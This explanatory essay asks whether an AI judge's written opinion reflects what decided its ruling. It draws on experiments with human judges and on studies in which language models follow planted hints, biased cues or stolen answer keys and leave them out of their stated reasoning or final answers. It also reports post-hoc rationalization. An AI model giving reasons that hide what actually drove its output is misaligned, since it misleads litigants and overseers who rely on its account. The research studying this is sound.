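# Whether an AI judge's written reasons reflect what determined its ruling

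## What it means for an AI judge's opinion to be faithful

When a court decides a case, it usually produces a ruling and an opinion. The ruling is the outcome, such as dismissing an appeal, and the opinion is the text the court publishes with the ruling to justify it. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acts as an AI judge when someone gives it the papers in a dispute and asks for a decision. It will produce both a ruling and an opinion with several pages of orderly legal reasoning.

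An AI judge's opinion is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that determined the ruling. A model can reach a ruling on one basis and defend it on another, and a reader of the opinion may have no way to notice. Both correct and incorrect rulings can come with faithful or unfaithful opinions.

### A deposit dispute

An example helps here. The case, the parties and the statute are all invented.

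A tenant moves out of a flat and sues for her $1,500 deposit, which the landlord has kept to pay for a damaged floor. The statute gives a landlord thirty days to send a written notice of deductions, and one who misses the deadline loses the right to deduct anything. The landlord sent his notice on the forty-first day after she moved out. He argues that the thirty days began when she returned the keys, eleven days after the move, which would make the notice just in time. The AI judge rules for the tenant. The only ground given in the opinion is that the thirty days began when she moved out, so the landlord missed the deadline.

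That is a respectable legal reason, but other details in the file could have influenced the ruling. The tenant mentioned that she teaches in a primary school and that she had been counting on the deposit to pay for her father's funeral. Her brief also came before the landlord's. None of this bears on the deadline or appears in the opinion. Features that nobody would think to check, such as the length of the briefs or the landlord's surname, could also have influenced the ruling.

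### How a model writes a ruling and an opinion

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the program runs a very large calculation over the instructions, the file and the text it has written so far. It then adds the token and runs the calculation again. Nobody wrote the rules of that calculation by hand. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, models learn their own strategies from training data, in a form that their developers cannot simply read. The company admits that it does not understand how models do most of what they do.

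Each token the model writes depends on the earlier ones, so it matters whether the instructions ask for the ruling or the reasons first. If the model writes the ruling first, such as "claim allowed", those words become part of the input for every sentence of the opinion. If it writes the reasons first, they are part of the input when it produces the ruling, so they can influence the ruling, though they don't necessarily do so.

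One reason to doubt that an AI judge's opinion is faithful is that models sometimes choose an ending before writing the words that lead to it. Anthropic's researchers gave one of the company's models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and found the concept of a rabbit active inside the model before it had begun the second line. When they suppressed that concept, the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted the concept of green, it ended the line with "green". The experiment does not show that models pick the winner of a case before they start on the reasons, but it does show that the order in which a model writes things is a poor guide to the order in which it settles them.

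Before the final answer, many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which they break the problem down and try out alternatives. A trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Reasoning models*. The software developer Armin Ronacher, writing in August 2026, describes the trace as ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad and that other software then separates from the answer.

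The reader of the answer generally does not get to see that scratchpad. OpenAI withholds the raw trace and offers a summary on request. The developer documentation of Anthropic likewise describes the visible "thinking" text as a summary of the model's reasoning. A court that buys such a service would therefore have the opinion and, at most, a digest of the trace. (The sequence is not always tidy, either. Some of OpenAI's models can write visible text before and in between stretches of hidden reasoning.)

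"The model's reasoning" can refer to three things: the computation, which is the arithmetic that produces each token; the reasoning trace, which is text the model generates before its answer; and the opinion, which is text it generates for the parties to read. The two texts can affect the ruling only by becoming input to further computation, so an opinion written after the ruling cannot affect it, though it may still accurately describe what did. The opinion can also agree with the trace in every detail while both misdescribe the computation. Comparing the two texts can therefore expose a discrepancy, but finding none does not show that the opinion describes the computation accurately.

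### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations, terms researchers still use. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An AI judge's opinion is therefore plausible if readers find its reasons convincing, and faithful if it correctly states what determined the ruling.

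Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two calculations running in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its exact last digit. But when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is plausible but not faithful. The researchers guess that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. If that is right, the same mismatch seems likely in law, because the written record has many polished opinions and very little about what the judges were thinking.

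Reasons that are faithful but implausible are harder to find in practice, because nobody would want to publish them. In the deposit case, an example would be the one-sentence opinion "The tenant wins because her brief came first." That opinion would be faithful if the order of the briefs did decide the case, but no lawyer would accept it.

A model's written reasons can match the process that produced its answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers saw that the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64, was also represented inside the model. When Claude was given a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, along with a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that would lead there. This is post-hoc rationalization, which means composing reasons to defend a result reached on other grounds. The written steps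 can look equally good in both cases.

This is why Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human readers cannot judge faithfulness. A reader who already understood how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation, and a reader who doesn't can only report whether the explanation is convincing. Expertise in tenancy law doesn't help, because it doesn't tell the reader how the model works. In their courtroom example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it for the program's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

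They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation only approximates the process it explains, so a determined critic will always find some input where the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, but adds that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it. The paper notes that some explanation methods could not have been describing the model, because they gave the same output even after researchers had randomized its weights (the numbers that hold everything it learned in training).

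### Omission and idle citation

An opinion can misreport its grounds in two ways. Omission is leaving out a factor that affected the ruling, and idle citation is giving a reason that made no difference to it. Suppose an AI judge rules for a tenant who is a schoolteacher, and its opinion cites the landlord's late notice but doesn't mention her job. If someone changes only her job, to debt collector, and the judge now rules for the landlord, the original opinion omitted a factor. If someone instead moves the notice to the tenth day, within the deadline, and the judge still rules for the tenant, now because the damage to the floor was ordinary wear, the deadline was an idle citation. An opinion can have one of these faults without the other. For example, it might cite a ground that mattered and omit another that mattered as much.

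In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse: an intelligent, compassionate man of 54, or a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, it picked the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the older candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. The explanations mentioned traits, skills and age, but never gender. Before the swap, one explanation favored the younger candidate for her problem-solving skills. After the swap, another credited the older candidate with the experience that comes with age, though the age gap had not changed.

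The same researchers turned the idea into a measurement, which starts from the "concepts" in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders. For a question $x$ and a concept $C$ with the value $c$, they define the concept's causal effect as

$$CE(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\;\|\;P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of other values that the concept could have had, $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question with that one value changed, and $P(Y\mid x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers over repeated runs. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The formula gives the average amount by which the answers shift when only that concept changes. The researchers also compute how often the model's explanations imply that the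 concept had an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across all the concepts in the question, so it is high when the explanations more often cite the concepts that have larger effects on the answers.

The tenant's occupation is an omission if it has a large effect on the ruling but the judge's opinions never mention it. The notice deadline is an idle citation if the opinions almost always mention it but it has almost no effect. A single score can't distinguish the two, and Matton and colleagues argue that knowing which concepts an explanation misreports is at least as important as knowing how unfaithful it is overall. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests for idle citation in legal texts by swapping the legal authority in the prompt and checking whether the verdict changes.

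In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers have been too quick to call a reasoning trace unfaithful because it omits a factor that mattered. They argue that condensing a computation spread across a network into a few paragraphs must lose detail, so an omission may show only that the account is incomplete. As some evidence, they found that giving a model more attempts raised the chance that at least one trace would mention an answer suggested by a professor. The increase was steep for one of their three models, but extra attempts did little for suggestions hidden in the formatting or metadata.

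The objection is partly fair, since human judges don't list everything that crossed their minds either. But a litigant gets one opinion, not the best of sixteen, and it matters what that opinion leaves out. Omitting the colour of the damaged floor merely makes it shorter. If it omits a fact that tipped the result and that the law forbids the judge to consider, the landlord doesn't learn what he most needed to know, whatever we call the omission.

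A cited factor can seem idle when a ruling has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the missed deadline alone was enough for the tenant to win, and so was the funeral. She would still win if either one were removed, so a test that removes one factor at a time would wrongly count both as idle. Only removing both together would show that they mattered.

### The persuasion standard

Volokh (2019), a law professor, proposes a test for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* that deliberately sets faithfulness aside. He argues that we should accept an AI judge once expert evaluators find its opinions at least as persuasive as those of average human judges. The evaluators, perhaps a panel of retired judges, would not know which opinions came from the machine, and they would assess whether each opinion persuaded them to agree rather than how well crafted it was. Volokh proposes this standard for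 questions of law and the application of law to facts. For fact-finding, he would use test cases where the examiners already know the truth. He grants that the program's explanations "might not match the actual internal reasons" for its decisions, but thinks this makes it no worse than a human judge.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is a test of plausibility. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also calls plausibility "persuasiveness" and defines it without regard to whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Volokh would probably accept this description, since his first principle is to look at the output and ignore the method.

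The definitions are hard to apply to the machine Volokh has in mind, though. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each one is, and adopt the result with the highest score. A comparison of scores would determine the ruling, but the opinion would never mention it. The notice deadline might still affect the ruling, because without it the opinion for the tenant would presumably score lower. The funeral might also raise the score if it affects how the other facts read. So the design alone doesn't show whether the stated reasons affected the ruling. Someone would have to change the facts and see whether the ruling changes.

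### Who relies on the reasons

The losing party has the most immediate use for a faithful opinion. The landlord reads that he lost because of the deadline, so he appeals on that point, with evidence about the keys. If the tenant's job actually decided the case, he could win on the deadline, get a new hearing before the same model, and lose again for a different stated reason. He would also never learn that the influence of the tenant's job gave him a stronger ground for appeal.

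El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, also warn that an unfaithful explanation from legal AI can make biased or arbitrary reasoning look principled. They trained a classifier on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Its explanations were scores for individual words rather than prose, so it is quite different from an AI judge. A change in training meant to reduce bias left the disparities between groups unchanged and made the explanations less faithful. They conclude that people must measure a system's fairness directly rather than infer it from the quality of its explanations.

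How much faithfulness matters to an appeal court depends on the kind of review it carries out. It matters less if the court decides the legal question afresh. If the landlord missed the deadline, the tenant should get her money, whatever determined the AI judge's ruling. But in many appeals, the law leaves the first judge some discretion. The appeal court then tends to defer, and it looks to the opinion for evidence that the judge weighed the right things. An unfaithful opinion is bad evidence of that, but it may still be very persuasive, since, as Volokh points out, trial judges often write to persuade the appeal court to affirm.

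The next tenant, whose landlord sent his notice on the fortieth day, reads in the opinion that a landlord loses his deductions if his notice is late, so she sues. She has good reason to expect the same model to rule for her if the deadline decided the first case. But if the funeral or the teaching job decided it, she has paid a filing fee because of a rule that the model does not follow.

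## Experiments with human judges, and with a model given the same case

Legal scholars have argued for more than a century that judges' published opinions don't reveal what drives their decisions. The claim is hard to check in a real court, because nobody can rerun a case with a different defendant. In an experiment, researchers can give many judges the same file, change one detail for half of them, and compare the rulings. If the detail changes the rulings but never appears in the opinions, some of the opinions must have left out something that affected the ruling.

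### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a case at the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Their *Online Appendix* reproduces the case file and everything the judges wrote.

The defendant was the most senior officer in a national army. During the Bosnian war he had organized ammunition, fuel and salaries for an armed group across the border, knowing that the group was killing civilians. A trial court sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting its crimes. The two sides agreed on the facts and agreed that the appeal depended on one question of law, whether the help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. If so, he would go free, because his help had been general.

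The researchers randomly varied two things, one of which was the precedent in the file. Some judges received a decision called *Vasiljević*, which described aiding and abetting as acts specifically directed at a crime. The others received *Šainović*, which rejected that requirement. Neither decision strictly bound the judges, because the facts were different and the helpful passages were arguably dicta, meaning remarks unnecessary to the earlier court's decision.

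The defendant also varied. Borislav Vuković was a Serb nationalist who had told the trial court that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died". Ante Horvat was a Croat who expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Crossing the two precedents with the two defendants gave four versions of the file, a 2×2 design.

The defendant mattered more than the precedent, the opposite of what law professors surveyed about the experiment had predicted. Of the 15 judges whose defendant was Vuković, 13 upheld the conviction, compared with 7 of the 17 whose defendant was Horvat. The paper's abstract reports this gap of 45 percentage points as "45 percent." The precedent had no detectable effect. The conviction was upheld by 9 of the 14 judges who read the precedent that helped the defense and by 11 of the 18 who read the one that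 helped the prosecution. In groups this small, even an effect of twenty points could easily go unnoticed.

The parties had already agreed that Vuković knew about the crimes, so his remark wasn't needed as evidence of his state of mind, which can matter to guilt. The remark, made years later, also couldn't change what "aiding and abetting" means.

The judges' opinions look like ordinary legal writing. Twenty discuss the precedent, and several discuss policy, such as the danger of making every arms supplier a criminal. None gives the defendant's character as a ground. According to the abstract, the opinions do not even mention character. This is almost true, but one judge who upheld Horvat's conviction referred in passing to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over", without giving it any weight.

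The opinions also show how the judges handled a precedent that went against their ruling. Among the judges who had Vuković, all five who discussed *Šainović* followed it, while five of the six who discussed *Vasiljević* declined to. One of them dismissed the *Vasiljević* passage as dicta. Another judge, who had *Šainović*, conceded that its helpful passage was also dicta, but wrote that it "should be transformed into decisional law". Both judges upheld the conviction. The precedent greatly changed what the judges wrote but, as far as anyone can tell, had little or no effect on how they ruled. This is idle citation across a whole group, and the opinions also omitted the defendant's character.

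Spamann and Klöhn's working paper gives the number of judges as 32, and the appendix has 32 entries, but their later article, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), gives 31. The missing judge may be the one whose entire opinion reads "Not sufficient time to form a judgment", since a later study excluded that entry as a refusal to decide. Three other judges seem to have entered the wrong ruling, because their reasons argue for the opposite one. The result holds if those three rulings are corrected, with 14 of 15 against 9 of 17, a gap of 40 percentage points.

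### The same appeal in seven countries

Spamann, Klöhn and six colleagues then gave the appeal to judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India. They had 299 judges in total, including 29 of the Americans. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) reports the results, and an earlier version, *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020), gives the details.

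The defendant effect replicated only weakly. Judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often, but by nine percentage points rather than 45, with a p-value of .06, just short of conventional statistical significance. The nine points include the Americans, so the gap in the other six countries was presumably smaller. One reason may be that the case was less balanced than the researchers had hoped. Judges upheld 81% of the convictions overall, which left limited room for the rate to rise. The researchers suspect that the gravity of the war crimes swayed the judges.

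The precedent had no clear effect either, even though the researchers had added a much stronger one outside the United States. This was the tribunal's own acquittal in the real case, with the names changed, so the facts were identical. Judges who read it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who read the precedent against the defendant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, when the judges then chose a prison term, they tended to give longer sentences if an example on the screen mentioned more years.

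In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges an ordinary car-accident case and found no effect of sympathy on their rulings, and at best weak evidence that the law made a difference. Across these studies, the evidence that legal sources influence rulings less than written opinions suggest is more consistent than the evidence that sympathy influences them instead.

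The Chinese judges are an exception, and their opinions were misleading in the opposite direction. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, analyzed 48 of them separately. Of those who read the tribunal's real decision, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who read the other two precedents. The design assigned fewer judges to the real decision, so the 60% comes from a small group, but the difference was still highly significant. The judges also spent more time on the precedent than on the statute. Yet only 29% mentioned a precedent in their reasons.

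The explanation is probably institutional. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, apart from a small set it selects. The Chinese judges left out precedent, a legitimate legal ground, because opinions in their system don't contain it, whereas American opinions are full of precedent whether or not it affected the ruling. In both countries the opinions followed local conventions. A language model that learns to write opinions from texts like these could learn the conventions very well without learning anything about what moved the judges.

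### How a biased ruling gets a lawful opinion

A judge swayed by something improper still has to write down a legal reason. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied where those reasons come from, in experiments with serving Chinese judges. In one case, described by Katz in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, a landlord was late in letting a tenant move in, and the judges had to set the compensation. They awarded the tenant more when the file described the landlord as having poor moral character.

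Liu and Li found that the judges reached such results by several routes, all of them familiar to lawyers. The deposit dispute from the previous section can illustrate each one. Suppose that the judge has taken a dislike to the landlord and wants the tenant to win. The illustrations are invented, but the techniques are those that Liu and Li list:

| Technique | What the judge could write in the deposit case |
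|---|---|
| Interpreting a legal standard to fit | The scratches on the floor are only "ordinary wear". |
| Interpreting a legal concept to fit | "Moving out" means leaving the flat, whatever happened to the keys. |
| Adjusting whether a law applies | An exception for landlords who are abroad does not cover a two-week holiday. |
| Inferring or denying causation | A leaking pipe warped the boards, and the tenant's plants did not. |
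| Inferring or denying foreseeability | No tenant could have expected a damp doormat to do such damage. |
| Drawing a different conclusion from the facts | Her email about "everything being back" shows that she had returned the keys that day. |

Any of these sentences could appear in an honest opinion, but a judge who disliked the tenant could write the opposite of each one and sound equally competent. Liu and Li conclude that their findings cast doubt on whether reasoned opinions guarantee transparency.

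Katz takes the silence of Spamann and Klöhn's judges as a sign that they were unaware of their own bias, rather than lying about it. He ran a similar experiment with 339 legal practitioners, who interpreted ambiguous rules in four short cases. In one case, they had to decide whether leaving plastic containers of drinking water in the open counted as littering. Some participants read that the water was for hikers, and others that it was for drug smugglers. Sympathy affected the practitioners' answers in two of the four cases, even when their written reasons never mentioned the detail that prompted it.

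That last check rules out the possibility that sympathy swayed only those of Katz's participants who admitted it, in which case the remaining opinions might all have been faithful. Katz also found that sympathy had less influence when he told people to follow the plain meaning of the text than when he asked them to consider the drafter's intention or good policy. The plain-meaning instruction made the rulings less biased, but it may not have made the reasons more accurate.

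### Writing the reasons first

The trouble may be that judges decide first and look for reasons afterwards. Liu, the co-author of the study of legal techniques, tested the reverse order in his dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016). In the case he gave Chinese judges, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hits someone, who is hospitalized for 56 days. The law requires him to pay for the victim's lost income, which is far more than he can easily afford. Some judges gave their decision and then their reasons, and others wrote their reasons first. Those who wrote their reasons first were more inclined to apply the law as it stood.

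Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, then used a file designed to make judges dislike the defendant. Judges who wrote reasons before deciding were again less biased, with the dislike affecting them significantly less than it affected judges who decided straight away. But requiring judges to deliberate for a period before deciding produced a similar improvement, so the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from the particular reasons a judge writes. If so, the opinion is a by-product of a more careful decision and can still misstate the grounds for that decision.

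This is also a reason to be cautious about applying the result to language models. A model can write its reasons before its ruling, but a pause would not affect it as it might affect a judge, because a program that waits ten minutes before running does the same calculation it would have done immediately.

In Liu's third experiment, the judges decided the case but delegated the writing of the reasons, as many judges do with their law clerks. Delegation reinforced the bias. This is the most worrying of his results for a court where a human judge decides and a machine drafts, as the Shenzhen court system allows. The judge would lose whatever discipline comes from having to write, and the parties would receive a polished opinion that may not reflect why the judge decided as he did. Liu did not test delegation to a machine, but a machine's greater speed and fluency seem unlikely to reduce the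 bias.

Being less biased is also different from following the rule, because sometimes the rule itself gives a harsh result and a judge has to choose between the rule and the fair outcome. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, designed four experiments to test whether having to give reasons makes judges less willing to depart from formal rules in such hard cases. They say earlier studies had not examined this question, although Liu's motorcycle case comes close. They also tested whether a precedent that departed from the rule in a hard case affects a later easy case, where rule and fairness agree, and whether giving reasons changes that influence. The distinction matters for reading Liu's results, because a judge who applies the rule more strictly after writing reasons has changed the ruling, but someone would still have to check whether the rule decided it.

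### GPT-4o on the same appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with the same two precedents and the same contrast between defendants. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy for the defendant did not. They tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the human judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist judge, meaning one that applies the legal materials and ignores the rest.

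When Spamann and Klöhn gave the appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools, the students, like the model, followed the precedent and not their sympathies. This is one reason students make poor stand-ins for judges in such research. Holste and Spamann (2025) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that we can plausibly learn about real courts only from fairly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges.

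Swapping the precedent changed GPT-4o's rulings but had no detectable effect on the federal judges'. That is good news about GPT-4o if one wants judges to follow precedent, and it also affects how far their written reasons can be believed. If GPT-4o and one of the judges both wrote that the conviction must stand because of *Šainović*, the model's opinion would be more credible on that point. This seems to exceed Volokh's standard, which is that we should not expect more sincerity from a machine than from a person.

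But showing that a cited factor affected the ruling isn't enough to show that the opinion is faithful. In the original materials, the briefs change along with the precedent. When the file contains *Šainović*, the prosecution claims in its brief that the decision settled any doubt about the law. When it contains *Vasiljević*, the defense claims the same about that decision. A model that sided with the more confident brief would produce the same pattern of rulings as a model that weighed the precedents, and its opinions would still discuss precedent. Telling the two apart would require changing the precedent while keeping the briefs' tone the same, or the reverse.

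The fact that a model ignores one irrelevant detail also doesn't show that it ignores others. In the nursing example from Matton and colleagues, the older model GPT-3.5 changed its answer when the candidates' genders changed, but never mentioned gender. GPT-4o ignored a hateful general's remarks about his enemies, but almost any reader of that file would recognize that the remarks were irrelevant. It might be more easily influenced by a less conspicuous detail, such as which brief comes first.

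Spamann chose an international tribunal partly because American judges would not know its law. But GPT-4o's training data very probably contained some of that law, including discussion of the real case, so the model may not have relied only on the file. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones could behave differently on this appeal. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post about the study, Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support human judges rather than try to replicate them entirely.

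### Which opinions were unfaithful?

It is tempting to go back to the 32 federal judges and ask which of them let the defendant's character decide. The data can't answer that. Each judge had two possible rulings, one for Vuković and one for Horvat, and the researchers could only ever see one of them. What the data do give is an estimate of the smallest share of judges who would have ruled differently. If the two groups of judges were alike apart from the defendant they received, then

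$$\Pr(\text{convict Vuković but free Horvat}) \;\geq\; \frac{13}{15}-\frac{7}{17} \;\approx\; 0.45$$

About 87% of judges would uphold Vuković's conviction, and 41% would uphold Horvat's. At most 41% would therefore uphold both, so at least 45% of all judges would uphold Vuković's conviction and overturn Horvat's, even though the law and the conduct are the same.

For the 13 judges who upheld Vuković's conviction, this means that at least seven or so would have freed Horvat. For the others, six or so at most, the defendant's character made no difference to the outcome. With so few judges, the true split could be quite different. Even a perfect estimate would not show which opinions came from judges who were swayed by the defendant's character. One of the 13 gave no reasons. The other 12 discuss similar law in a similar tone, and the best-written opinion may well come from a judge who was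 swayed.

The same limit applies when an experiment finds no average effect. If a precedent pushed some judges to convict and irritated an equal number into ruling the opposite way, the average would show no effect, even though the precedent had determined how each of those judges ruled.

A human judge who has just decided Vuković's appeal can't forget it before deciding Horvat's. A language model can decide each appeal with no memory of the other, as long as each run starts from a blank conversation. Researchers can take the file that produced an opinion, change one detail, and run the same model on it a hundred times. The answers may vary even when the file hasn't changed, so this gives probabilities rather than certainty about a single run. But it does compare the same judge on the same case, which no experiment on human judges has done.

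## Experiments that add an irrelevant cue and check whether the reasons mention it

Researchers can ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added cue, a detail that should not affect the answer. If the model switches to the answer the cue favors, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue. The design resembles Spamann and Klöhn's, except that researchers can see which of the model's answers changed and read the explanations for those answers.

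### The acknowledgment rate

Suppose a researcher has 100 files from deposit disputes, none of which mentions the tenant's job. She gives each one to an AI judge, which rules for the tenant in 40 cases and for the landlord in 60. She then adds a sentence to every file saying that the tenant teaches in a primary school, and runs them all again. The tenant now wins 12 of the 60 cases that the landlord had won.

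The researcher sets aside the other 88 cases, because the new sentence didn't change who won them. She reads the opinions in the remaining 12. Three of them say that the tenant's job counted in her favor, and nine discuss only the deadline and the floor. The acknowledgment rate is the share of changed rulings whose opinions admit the cue's influence:

$$\text{acknowledgment rate}=\frac{\text{changed rulings with an opinion that admits the cue's influence}}{\text{all rulings that changed toward the cue}}=\frac{3}{12}=25\%$$

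This rate doesn't measure how often the cue changes a ruling. Another AI judge might change only two rulings and acknowledge the tenant's job in neither, which would give it an acknowledgment rate of 0%. A court should probably still prefer that judge, because only two landlords would have lost for an unstated reason, compared with nine under the first judge.

Some rulings may also change by chance. If the researcher reran the original files and the tenant won four that she had lost before, about four of the 12 changes probably had nothing to do with her job. Those opinions would be accurate without mentioning it, so the true rate of mention would be closer to three in eight.

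### Exam questions with a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models reasoning problems with hints in the prompt, such as a pattern in where the answers appeared or an authority figure who favored one of them. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the hints systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

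In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint on models that write a long reasoning trace before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't evidence that the model disclosed what influenced its answer. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little, but they soon levelled off.

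Chen and colleagues tested two models, and Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad exam called MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six, which made 41,832 runs in all. For each question, Young picked a wrong answer at random and made all six hints point to it.

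One hint moved the chosen wrong answer to the top of the list. The other five were pieces of text, and they changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases in total. Young then measured in two ways whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched the reasoning for telltale words and passed anything without them to a panel of three other models.

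| Hint | What the model reads | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's count | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | It chose this answer in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor | A Stanford expert in the subject favors this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
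| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen key | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's count, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did not predict its rate well. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. In the two families where Young could compare an older model with a newer one, the newer model acknowledged the hint more often, though two pairs are not much evidence. The newest models he tested came out in early 2026, and a court buying a system today would probably get a more recent one.

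As in the deposit example, the acknowledgment rate needs to be read alongside how often the hints changed the answer. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hints in 68.3% of cases, far more than Seed-1.6-Flash, but they also changed its answers about twice as often (44.6% of runs, compared with 22.4%). Both models therefore followed a hint without acknowledging it in roughly one run out of seven.

The models were least likely to acknowledge following their own supposed earlier answer, which is like a judge following one of its own past rulings without citing it. They were most likely to acknowledge using the stolen answer key. Young suggests that training may have taught the models to flag ethical violations, whereas admitting deference to an expert or to an earlier answer may conflict with training to reason independently. He also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers (2025) with 445 logic puzzles,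 in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A father's funeral, unlike a stolen answer key, involves no ethical violation, so the higher rates in the table may be a poor guide to what an AI judge would acknowledge about a sympathetic tenant.

Chance could partly explain the low acknowledgment rate for the earlier-answer hint. Young ran each question once without a hint, on settings meant to minimize randomness, but he notes that models accessed over the internet may not give the same output twice. Moving the wrong answer to the top of the list changed the answer in 186 of 5,976 runs (about 3%). If chance alone produced as many changes with the earlier-answer hint, the hint would not have caused the change in more than a quarter of its 650 cases, and the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50% by Claude's count.

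A bigger problem is that the two ways of measuring acknowledgment give different results. The keyword method gives a rate of 82.6% overall, 13 points higher than Claude's, and the gap is 43 points for the professor hint. This is probably because a model can mention the professor and then write that it reached the same answer independently. The keyword search counts that as acknowledgment, but Claude was instructed to look for answers that depended on the hint. Similarly, a judge who calls a tenant's job "of course irrelevant" and then rules for her because of it has mentioned the job but denied its influence.

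The models' relative rankings are only partly stable across methods, though Young describes them as stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by keywords and seventh by Claude's count, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks ninth by keywords and third by Claude's count. Young didn't have people label a sample of the traces, so it is hard to tell which method is more accurate. Scores for the same model can also differ widely between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's, which he attributes to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

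### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

The rates so far come from the models' reasoning, but an AI judge's written opinion is part of its final answer. Young also searched the reasoning traces and final answers separately for words associated with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". On average, about 87.5% of the traces contained such a word, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. The gap appeared in all 12 models. It was widest in models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, where 93.0% of the traces contained such a word and none of the final answers did. Qwen3.5-27B was the most open, with such words in 99.3% of its traces and 79.9% of its final answers.

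Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorts the individual cases by where the words appeared, using a slightly different count of 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint:

| Where the telltale words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Trace and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

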